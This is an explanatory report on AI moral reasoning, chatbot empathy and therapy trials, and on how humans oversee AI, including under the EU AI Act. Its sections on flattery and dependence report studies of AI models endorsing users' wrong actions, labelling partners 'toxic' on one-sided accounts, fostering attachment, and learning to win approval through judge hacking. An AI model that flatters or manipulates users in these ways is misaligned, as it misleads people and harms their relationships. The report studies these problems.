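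Heat seems to have a smaller effect. *Heat and law enforcement* estimates that on days with an average temperature above 90°F (32°C), American judges dismiss just under 5% fewer cases and impose confinement terms about 6.5% longer. It found no clear effect on convictions, which also involve prosecutors and juries, and suggests this is because teamwork protects decisions from the heat.

Research on disgust has a similar history to research on hunger. Psychologists once reported that irrelevant disgust, from a bad smell for example, makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* combined 50 studies and found an average effect of d = .11. At that size, a disgusted person has about a 53% chance of judging more harshly than someone who isn't disgusted, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect disappeared after correcting for journals' preference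 for positive results (d = −.01). Bad smells therefore don't seem to make people's moral judgement much less reliable. But the result also weakens the case that bodily feeling drives moral judgement, because irrelevant disgust should then have a larger effect.

Critics of empathy argue that it favours people we can picture over larger numbers we can't. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people were more willing to compensate someone who had lost money if that person had already been selected at random than if the selection was still to come. Later evidence for this "identifiable victim effect" has replicated poorly. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) also found the effect, but a replication by Maier and colleagues did not. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated another well-known experiment with 2,003 people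 and found no support for the effect.

The finding that people favour their own group has replicated better. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated earlier experiments on charity with 1,403 Americans and confirmed a medium-sized preference for helping the in-group (d = 0.52). Some philosophers think people may rightly favour their compatriots, so this preference isn't clearly an error in a donor, though it would be in an asylum judge.

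The popular stories about hunger and disgust are therefore weak evidence against embodied judgement. Disagreement among asylum judges is much stronger evidence, because they have bodies, feelings and long experience and still do not come close to agreeing.

### How well do AI models reason about moral questions?

Inconsistent human judges could still be better than AI. MoReBench, by Chiu and colleagues, is one of the largest tests of moral reasoning in language models. Philosophers wrote scoring rubrics for its 1,000 dilemmas, listing what a good analysis of each should include. Leading models' written analyses scored only about 60% to 75%.

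Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had listed considerations, while the models had written open-ended answers, and a good answer needn't mention everything. They gave models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas and had another AI model check how many of the philosophers' points appeared in each new rubric. The three leading models they tested captured between 83.6% and 89.0% of those points.

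| Model | Philosophers' points captured in its rubric | Score for its open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B (small) | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B (small) | 81.2% | 54.4% |

This is good evidence that models know which considerations philosophers raise. But a small, old model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have the necessary moral knowledge. It could also mean that the measure is too easy, because a list of common moral considerations will match many of the philosophers' points whatever the dilemma. There is also no figure for how much of one philosopher's rubric another would capture, so it is unclear whether 89% is above or below the human standard.

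Points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. Many of the models' additional points were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. On consequences, harms and benefits, the counts were about equal, with 878 points unique to the models and 917 unique to the philosophers. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique, and its own rubrics had the highest ratio, 4.44 to 1, so it may have been biased towards its own wording.

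Zhu and Lazar then had AI models reword the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that seemed too specific under the benchmark's own rules. The average score for open-ended answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%. Either small models are nearly as good at this as large ones, or the revised test no longer measures the difference.

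Zhu and Lazar also cite less encouraging research by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even when the right answer was fairly clear. As with the asylum judges, a model that changes its verdict because of an irrelevant detail must be wrong in one of the two versions. Emotional language can therefore sway a model without feelings, much as feelings can mislead people.

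They also cite EgoNormia, a test by Rezaei and colleagues of how well models judge appropriate behaviour from first-person video. The models did far worse than people. This result best fits Dreyfus's argument, because the right behaviour depends on where people are standing, what they are holding and what they are about to do. But the models may have failed because they were bad at following video, and developers could improve that skill without giving them a body.

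Zhu and Lazar accept that a model can write a good rubric and still fail in messier settings, where it has to notice for itself what matters. Supervising an agent often requires this kind of noticing. For example, the accounting agent that released $15,000 of restricted money had to notice, without being asked, that there was a question about donors' rights.

### Agreement and approval are not correctness

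Researchers often grade a model's moral judgement by how well it agrees with people, but agreement alone can't show that either is right. On yes-or-no questions, a person and a model that give the same answer are both right or both wrong, so their accuracy can differ only on the questions where they disagree. If people are right a share h of the time, the model is right a share m of the time and they agree on a share A of the questions, then

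|m − h| ≤ 1 − A

If people are right 80% of the time and a model agrees with them on 90% of questions, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. A model that agreed with people on every question would be as accurate as they are and would repeat all their errors, including approval of slavery in a society that accepted it.

People also disagree with one another, so a model can agree with only some of them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and language models' choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Most models shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers. They differed over family dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer of them. About 17% of people's choices went against the majority view, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models'. The models also rarely chose to flip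 a coin when they could.

Dickerson and colleagues worry that such decisiveness hides reasonable disagreement. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets many people against one model answering repeatedly, and a single person might also be consistent. The models were also older, and training them on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's. But a hospital that used one model everywhere would replace many people's varied errors with the same error in every case.

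Favourable ratings don't prove that a model's moral advice is good either. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice slightly above that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. The ratings show that people found the advice convincing, but a clear, sympathetic answer can be wrong, and the raters never saw what happened to anyone who followed it. Developers also train models partly on people's approval, which can lead to the judge hacking described earlier.

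Consistency tests avoid some of these problems, but they can only expose errors. A judge who refused every asylum claim would be perfectly consistent.

### When people hear the AI's view first

A person can be a good check on AI only if her judgement is at least partly her own. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested how easily AI changes people's moral judgements. They randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups and gave them 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered alone. Another answered on a video call after hearing actors, posing as participants, all give the same answer. The other two groups heard recordings in a robotic voice, played by a researcher, which they believed came from an AI system. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral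 reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI gave an answer that went against common moral views.

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did. On the study's index, where a lower score means more conformity, the average was 1.23 for the AI with reasons, 1.12 for the human majority and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, but with about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a real difference.

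Participants answered both aloud and on a private form. In the group with the human majority, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the private ones, so many people were only pretending to agree. In the group that heard the AI's reasons, only 2.6% differed. Venerina and colleagues conclude these participants had really changed their minds. One said the AI had made the decision clearer, but that "the authorship was mine".

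These findings warrant caution. The human majority gave no reasons, so the machine's reasons may have persuaded people regardless of their source. People also have less cause to hide disagreement with a machine, which could explain why their two answers matched. The researchers didn't check whether the changes lasted. Their paper also confusingly describes the index as a distance from answers based on the group with no outside influence. Under that description, a low score would look like independence.

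Another experiment found that AI had less effect on people's decisions. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) had 217 students discuss in groups of three how a self-driving car should weigh passengers' lives against pedestrians'. In some groups, one member was secretly GPT-5, which either supported the others or challenged them. The AI changed how the students argued, but their final choices depended mainly on what they had thought at the start. The two results can both be right, because these students could also talk to another person and the AI wasn't trying to defend an unpopular answer.

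An organisation that relies on a person to catch moral errors should take the first result seriously. Suppose an AI system makes 10 morally wrong recommendations, and a reviewer working alone would accept 3 of them. If the system's reasons persuade her to accept another 4, then 7 get through. Each is recorded as a human decision because she signed it off, but she hasn't given an independent second opinion. Shi and colleagues similarly found that AI suggestions made raters repeat the AI's mistakes. Venerina and colleagues also cite earlier research by Krügel and colleagues in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated its influence, so asking the reviewer can't establish whether she decided independently.

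It would be better to give her the facts of the case first and have her record a view before she sees the recommendation. Answering first had disappointing results in the medical trials, and these experiments did not test it on moral questions. But it would at least show how often she changes her mind, and in which direction.

### Who has the right to decide?

Even a perfectly accurate AI system might lack the standing to decide. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and neither point depends on people being more accurate than AI.

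The political philosopher David Estlund gives a secular argument for a similar view. He points out that knowing the right answer doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. A passer-by who understands asylum law better than the judge can't decide the case. The judge's authority comes from a public procedure that citizens can challenge and change, and an AI system doesn't gain that authority by scoring well on a test.

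One reply draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by relying on their own judgement. If an AI system reliably allocated kidneys better than doctors, a hospital that insisted on human judgement would have to justify the resulting deaths. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. But an asylum judge decides about somebody else's life, so the exception doesn't obviously cover her.

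These positions are closer than they look. The Pope called for human oversight, which doesn't require a person to make every judgement, and Estlund's argument would allow a legislature to authorise the use of an AI system, much as it authorises a court. Raz's argument depends on good evidence that the system judges better, which is missing for moral questions. Standing most clearly requires that people choose the rules, can change them and answer for the results. It gives little support to a reviewer who approves whatever the system recommends, because she is present but isn't deciding anything.

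Many people seem to distinguish between setting moral rules and enforcing them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which people rated AI more favourably than human staff for upholding rules that somebody else had made. They thought that AI had no hidden motives. A clothing company might, for example, ban its suppliers from using forced labour and have AI check every supplier's records for violations. The studies measured what consumers accept, not what is legitimate. Enforcing a rule can also require fresh moral judgement, such as deciding whether a worker whose employer holds her passport is free to leave.

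### The value of moral practice

Vallor's concern would remain even if AI had accuracy and standing. Someone who always follows correct moral advice may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that moral understanding includes being able to give the reasons for a judgement and apply them to new cases, and people don't get this just by accepting an answer. They would need that understanding to choose the rules for an AI system, or to notice that a rule has started to do harm.

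Nobody has yet shown that using AI weakens moral skill. The studies of skill loss described earlier concerned colonoscopy, programming, mathematics and similar work. Moral judgement may be more robust than those skills because people also practise it at home and among friends, or more fragile because mistakes can be harder to discover. A doctor who misses a growth can sometimes find out later, while someone who makes an unfair decision may never hear about it.

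An asylum seeker shouldn't have to accept a worse decision so that a judge can develop her own character through practice. Where AI is clearly more accurate, it would be fairer to let people practise on closed cases, or to have them argue about a live case before they see the system's recommendation. Practice has a different value in work such as caring for someone who is ill, where the person wants attention as well as a correct decision.

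AI might even help people practise. In the study by Jin and colleagues, students with a supportive AI teammate gave reasons for their claims and acknowledged their limits more often than students in all-human groups. The experiment covered a single short discussion, so it doesn't show whether they would reason better later without the AI.

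## Should emotional support and care stay with people?

Readers tend to rate AI's written replies as kinder than people's, and some therapy chatbots have reduced symptoms in trials. The evidence that AI can replace a caring relationship is much weaker. Someone who is frightened or grieving often wants attention as well as good advice, and many people think only another person can give that attention. People can also come to prefer a warm or flattering chatbot that does them no good.

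### What empathy includes

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) distinguish three parts of empathy. Cognitive empathy is recognising what someone feels, emotional empathy is feeling something similar, and motivational empathy is wanting to help. These don't always occur together. A nurse can see that a patient is afraid without feeling afraid, and a friend can share someone's panic without being any help.

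Studies of AI empathy mostly measure how caring a reply seems to people, which doesn't show whether the AI cares.

Most of the research has measured the quality of written replies, which is also different from the quality of the outcome or the relationship. After a death, a friend may sit up all night with someone and say clumsy things that do nothing for the grief, yet the person may still value the visit for years.

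### How people rate AI's replies

*The Kindness Machine* reports four experiments in which Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked 556 people to compare replies to descriptions of good and bad personal experiences. They found AI's replies more compassionate than those of skilled human writers, even when they knew which replies came from AI. AI's replies also did better than those of trained crisis responders. But the participants were judging replies to somebody else's experiences, and crisis responders normally have a conversation instead of writing a single message.

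In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by AI. The researchers attributed some of the replies to a person. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive than the others and felt better after reading them, but valued them less if they suspected that the person had used AI. The label mattered most for replies that emphasised caring about participants and sharing their feelings. According to Festor and colleagues, participants were also willing to wait much longer for a human reply when they could have had an AI one immediately.

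Festor and colleagues found a smaller penalty for the AI label. In two experiments, with 641 and 500 people, participants rated advice to a friend whose relationship might be ending. GPT-4 wrote half of the texts and people wrote the other half, and the researchers varied the labels independently of the true author. They found no clear effect of the label in the first experiment, but they excluded nearly a third of the original participants for not remembering what they had been told about the author.

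The second experiment made the labels more obvious. On a five-point scale, AI's advice scored 0.59 higher than people's for overall quality, while an AI label lowered the score by 0.31, not enough to cancel that advantage. AI's advice also scored higher for recognising feelings and motivation to help, but not for sharing feelings. The label lowered the scores for sharing feelings. It may also have lowered the other two, but those results missed the study's strict threshold of .01 (p = .04 and .012).

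The two teams may disagree because Rubin's participants were receiving support themselves, while Festor's were judging advice meant for someone else. A person in distress has more reason to care whether anybody is really listening.

*The AI Empathy Choice Paradox* reports four studies in which 691 participants could choose empathy from a person or from AI, and they chose a person in about 60% of trials. When they chose AI, however, they rated the replies as better and more effortful, and felt more heard. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, the researchers' own account, explains that some participants imagined situations such as a rejected marriage proposal, while others described real problems. Participants rated the replies after choosing the source, so AI's higher ratings may reflect that people who often chose it were more inclined to like its replies.

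The researchers call this a paradox, but it needn't be one, because a recipient can reasonably want a message that a person gave up time to write, even if it is less well written.

### Do therapy chatbots improve people's health?

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) report that 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used Therabot or joined a waiting list, and that those who used it improved more. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average falls of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about weight and body image.

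Those percentages include any improvement that would have happened without treatment. The trial shows that Therabot was better than waiting, but none of its participants were assigned to ordinary therapy for comparison. Dartmouth's researchers call the results comparable to those of outpatient therapy, based on other studies with different patients.

A larger trial in Israel did include human care. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list. Kai's users ended up about two points less anxious than either other group, on a scale from 0 to 21. Their depression also fell compared with the waiting list.

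The details are less impressive. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be a fuller report on the same trial, shows that anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among Kai's users. It rose by about 1.2 points in both other groups, and that rise accounts for more than half of the difference between them and Kai's users. Group therapy therefore had no measurable benefit for anxiety, so it is a weak comparison. The therapy groups had about 20 students each, according to Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*, so we can conclude little about individual therapy. Shoshani is chief psychologist at Kai.ai, as HCPLive notes. *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* (Baranwal, 2026) reports no serious adverse effects.

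The most careful comparison of AI with human support is a Swedish study, *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). In it, 263 adults took an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to test anxious thoughts and face what they fear. Some received weekly written feedback from a therapist, and others received feedback that AI had drafted and a psychologist had checked. The researchers told half of each group the truth about who wrote their feedback and misled the other half.

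At the end, the AI group scored 1.15 points worse on a 68-point scale of social anxiety, with an interval from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI feedback as no worse than human feedback only if they could rule out a disadvantage of 3.32 points. They couldn't, partly because the trial stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 people.

Whom participants believed they were hearing from also made no detectable difference, although 74% of people had rated treatment with human feedback as more credible beforehand. This seems to conflict with Rubin's results, but a label could affect how a message feels without changing anxiety nine weeks later. Many participants also doubted what the researchers had told them. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that the author was human, people who had been told it was a human averaged only 46.5.

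A more basic problem with the Swedish trial as a test of human contact is that people who did the course without feedback improved about as much as those who got it. If written feedback adds little to a good self-help course, it's no surprise that AI and therapists did equally well at giving it. But only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group completed the final questionnaire, so the trial could have missed a real benefit from feedback.

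| Trial | Length | Comparison | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot (Heinz and colleagues) | 4 weeks, then 4 weeks of optional use | Waiting list | Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 replies |
| Kai (Shoshani and colleagues) | 12 weeks, with a follow-up 3 months later | Group therapy; waiting list | No serious adverse effects |
| AI-drafted feedback (Hlynsson and colleagues) | 9 weeks | Human feedback; self-help; waiting list | No serious adverse events due to treatment |

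Smaller trials have often found no benefit. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, neither AI nor a human peer counsellor did better than no treatment in the main analysis. The peer counsellor did better when the researchers excluded the three people who had dropped out, but a result that depends on so few people is fragile. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) found no significant differences between a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and questionnaires alone among 185 adults.

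*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports a trial that offered the chatbot Wysa to patients waiting for therapy in London. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The trial lost track of 30 of its 76 patients, so it can't rule out a benefit, but its results are a reason not to assume that a chatbot must be better than nothing. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* cites a meta-analysis with a more favourable result for depression, an average effect of g = 0.61, but small or unclear effects on anxiety and wellbeing.

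### Flattery

A person who wants to help a friend will sometimes disagree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models disagreed with the forum in 51% of the cases where it had voted that the poster was in the wrong.

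The researchers then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a more critical AI. People who talked to the flattering AI ended up about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they were right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. One likely reason for the effect is that the flattering AI said less about the other person's point of view. The study measured what people intended to do, so some may have apologised anyway.

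Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, that of leaving users with false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

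In some of these conversations, Claude called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages and told users when to send them. Some users later regretted sending such messages, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. Training models on such ratings could therefore lead to judge hacking, in which a model learns to win users' approval instead of helping them.

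The 8% measures risk, not harm. Claude rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and although more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, it could still have confused many mild cases with moderate ones. The researchers also saw only what users typed, so they may have missed people who regretted a message but never came back to say so.

### Dependence

Comforting conversations can also leave people wanting more without making them feel better over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking and claiming to have feelings, or to make it cooler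 and more formal.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points. Meanwhile, people became more attached, reporting more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the narrow interval rules out all but a tiny average benefit or harm.

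Kirk and colleagues looked in particular for people who came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern found in addiction. They express the added risk as a "number needed to harm":

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

About 4 more people in every 100 (1 in 23) showed the pattern with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cooler ones. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, the increase was about 9 in every 100 (1 in 11).

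Overall, 23% of participants showed the pattern, but about a quarter would show it even if people's liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. The differences between randomly assigned groups are better evidence, though they don't amount to a diagnosis of addiction.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research on another form of dependence. Users who depended on Replika, a companion chatbot, often felt that it had needs they had to meet. Trying to meet them takes up the user's time and causes worry, and it benefits no one else unless the chatbot really does have needs.

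In the Kai trial, very lonely students used the chatbot about twice as much as the least lonely ones, and lonelier students tended to improve more. The people most likely to rely heavily on a chatbot may therefore also be the ones it helps most. To tell useful support from dependence, researchers would need to know whether these students later spent more or less time with other people.

### The limits of human care

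Many people have no attentive, skilled and available person to turn to, so comparing AI with such a person is unfair. Dartmouth reports that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Therabot's users often wrote to it in the middle of the night, when few therapists are working.

People also get tired, so a counsellor may have little patience left after a day of listening to distressed callers, while a chatbot's replies don't get shorter or colder as the day goes on. People also sympathise more readily with friends and family than with strangers, which can distort their moral choices. But Origo's *Ezt az egy dolgot soha ne kérje a ChatGPT-től!* (2026) describes a Brown University study in which some chatbot replies also reflected bias, about gender, culture or religion.

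People are also not especially good at knowing what others feel, which limits how much their empathy can help. The psychologist William Ickes filmed pairs of people talking, then asked each to guess what the other had been thinking at particular moments. Strangers were roughly 20% accurate, and even close friends and married couples seldom scored above about 35%.

Professional training doesn't guarantee a better session either. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a company announcement, reports that clinicians who didn't know the source scored 74% of its AI-powered sessions above the threshold for the top 10% of human sessions. These scores measure technique, so they don't show that patients recovered. By contrast, Dolan's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (2026) reports that chatbots in another study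 were very good at expressing empathy but struggled to adapt CBT techniques to the individual.

### Who should do what?

AI could draft messages that a human helper checks and sends. Hlynsson and colleagues estimate that therapists in online treatment spend about 20 minutes a week on feedback for each patient. If checking a draft took five minutes, ten hours of work would cover 120 patients instead of 30. Drafts may also improve what people write. Hlynsson and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which AI help made volunteers' messages of support 19.6% more empathic.

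It is unclear how much human review adds. In the Swedish trial, the psychologist approved every AI draft without changing a word. The drafts may all have been good, or the psychologist may have missed problems, as other reviewers of AI work often do. Planting a few unsuitable drafts would have helped show which was true.

This design also raises a question of honesty. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that some patients in the Swedish trial wrote back that nobody had ever understood them so well and that the therapist had chosen the right profession, although the therapist hadn't written the message. Telling patients about the AI might make the message mean less to them, as Rubin's results suggest, but hiding it gives them a false idea of the relationship. The Swedish researchers had consent to mislead people and offered them the truth afterwards, which an ordinary clinic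 could hardly do.

In a second design, the AI talks to people on its own and refers them to a human when something seems wrong. Therabot showed a button for calling a crisis line if it detected suicidal thoughts, and Kai passed worrying conversations to clinicians. This design reaches far more people, but it depends on the AI noticing a crisis. In the Brown University study, chatbots sometimes responded badly to remarks about suicide or failed to direct people to professional help.

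Even a good detector creates a lot of work for the staff who review what it flags. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 conversation in 300. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 30,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90, miss 10 and raise 598 false alarms. Staff would have to review nearly 700 conversations, only 13% of them serious, and could easily develop approval fatigue.

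The trials can't show how well referral works for the people who need it most, because the Kai and Swedish trials both excluded people at significant risk of suicide. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, said in 2025 that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. His view is supported by the trial, in which 106 people had access to the chatbot and staff intervened or made corrections 28 times. Models have improved since then, but a service would still need evidence from high-risk patients before it removed the staff.

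Leaving care entirely to people makes most sense when the relationship is a large part of what someone wants, such as when they are dying or have just lost a child. Care can also mean washing someone, holding their hand or noticing that they have stopped eating, which trials of written messages don't test. But a rule that only people may give support would leave many patients on a waiting list, where some get worse.

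People can also combine AI and human support. Tulbure (2026) added a chatbot to group therapy led by a human. Most students stayed with the programme, but the study had no control group, so it can't show what the chatbot contributed. None of these studies compared AI drafts, AI with referral and human care alone in the same patients.

Until someone does, patients' own wishes are a reasonable guide. Before the Swedish trial began, 49% of participants said they would prefer feedback from a person, 37% had no preference and 13% preferred AI. A clinic that offered AI to those who didn't mind it could keep more of its therapists' time for patients who are in crisis or want a person.

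## Who answers for the result, and what must an overseer be able to do?

The psychologist in the Swedish trial read every message that AI drafted for patients. But someone reading messages one at a time can't tell whether patients as a group are getting worse, and in an ordinary clinic may have no power to withdraw the system. A steward decides whether to use an AI system, sets its limits in advance, watches its effects over time and can stop it. When nobody clearly holds these powers, the blame for a failure can fall on whoever was most directly involved.

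### What checking each output misses

*Keeping an Eye on AI* gives the example of an employer that uses AI to score recorded job interviews. One part of the system transcribes the applicant's answers. Another part, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates the applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially when English isn't the applicant's first language, so a good applicant can get a low score. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to interview in person, and she can ignore any score she distrusts.

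Suppose these errors cost applicants with another first language five points on average. The manager will rarely notice, because a score of 71 looks as reasonable as a score of 76. The gap shows up only in the averages of large groups. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, the difference between two groups' averages has a standard error (its typical error due to chance) of

15 × √(2/n)

where n is the number of applicants in each group. With 10 in each group, the standard error is 6.7 points, which is enough to hide a five-point gap. With 200 in each, it is 1.5 points, and the gap stands out. Somebody therefore has to look at scores over months, and compare applicants of similar ability, since a gap could have other causes.

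In the example, a technician monitors the scores of different groups, and compliance officers judge whether a difference is unfair. Either can stop the system, while the manager can only set aside individual scores. Some stewardship should happen before anyone applies. The employer could test the system on people with a range of accents and decide not to buy it, or require a person to assess every interview with poor sound.

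### Six conditions for effective oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so appointing an overseer isn't enough. To intervene successfully, an overseer needs authority, expertise, willingness, awareness of the situation, coordination with other overseers and a feasible way to intervene. The table applies these conditions to the hiring manager.

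| Condition | What the manager needs | If only this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to set a score aside | She knows the score is wrong but has to use it |
| Expertise | The ability to assess an interview herself | She rejects the score but can't replace it with a better judgement |
| Willingness | Readiness to cause a delay and defend it | She lets the score stand because her boss rewards speed |
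| Awareness | A warning about poor sound, and an understanding of what it means | She sees no reason to intervene |
| Coordination | A clear agreement with the technician about who does what | Each assumes that the other has dealt with the problem |
| Feasibility | Time to watch the interview | She has 400 interviews to watch by tomorrow |

When the researchers worked through this example, they found a coordination problem of their own. Two people had formal oversight duties, and there was a risk that neither would take responsibility.

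If the manager needs all six conditions to prevent a harm, her chance of preventing it is

c₁ × c₂ × c₃ × c₄ × c₅ × c₆

where each c is the chance that one condition holds, given that the ones before it do. If every c is 90%, she succeeds only 53% of the time. If she has enough time in just 10% of cases and the other five stay at 90%, she succeeds about 6% of the time. Perfect training would then raise this to only about 7%, so the employer would do better to give her more time.

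A second overseer can make up for some of these failures. If two overseers each have a 53% chance of succeeding and fail independently, at least one succeeds 78% of the time. But their failures often won't be independent, because both overseers may rely on the same faulty transcript.

The researchers tried their framework on four jobs, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, by documenting how oversight would work in each. Doing so helped them spot gaps on paper, but it doesn't show that meeting all the framework's conditions reduces harm in practice.

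### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to select job applicants. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 26, partly because technical standards were late, but left their wording unchanged.

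| Article | Who has the duty | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, AI literacy | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Take measures to support staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14, human oversight | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
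| 26, deployers | Deployers of high-risk systems | Appoint capable overseers and monitor the system | The same dates as Article 14 |

*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers to enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and halt the system safely. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This last requirement may not help much, since urging people to be sceptical of AI did not improve their performance in the experiments described earlier.

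When a system remotely identifies someone by their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. But if EU or national lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, they can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match could deprive someone of their freedom.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell job applicants that the system is in use. Together, the two articles cover authority, expertise, awareness and the means to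 intervene, but not an overseer's willingness to do so, which a target for faster hiring could easily undermine.

Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They must now support its development but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. According to the amending law, the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for small companies. An employer could now satisfy Article 4 with a course that leaves some staff unable to recognise a bad score, though Article 26 will still require the hiring manager to be competent.

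The Act also makes a large exception for older systems. If a company starts using the interview system before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to the system only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Blame without control

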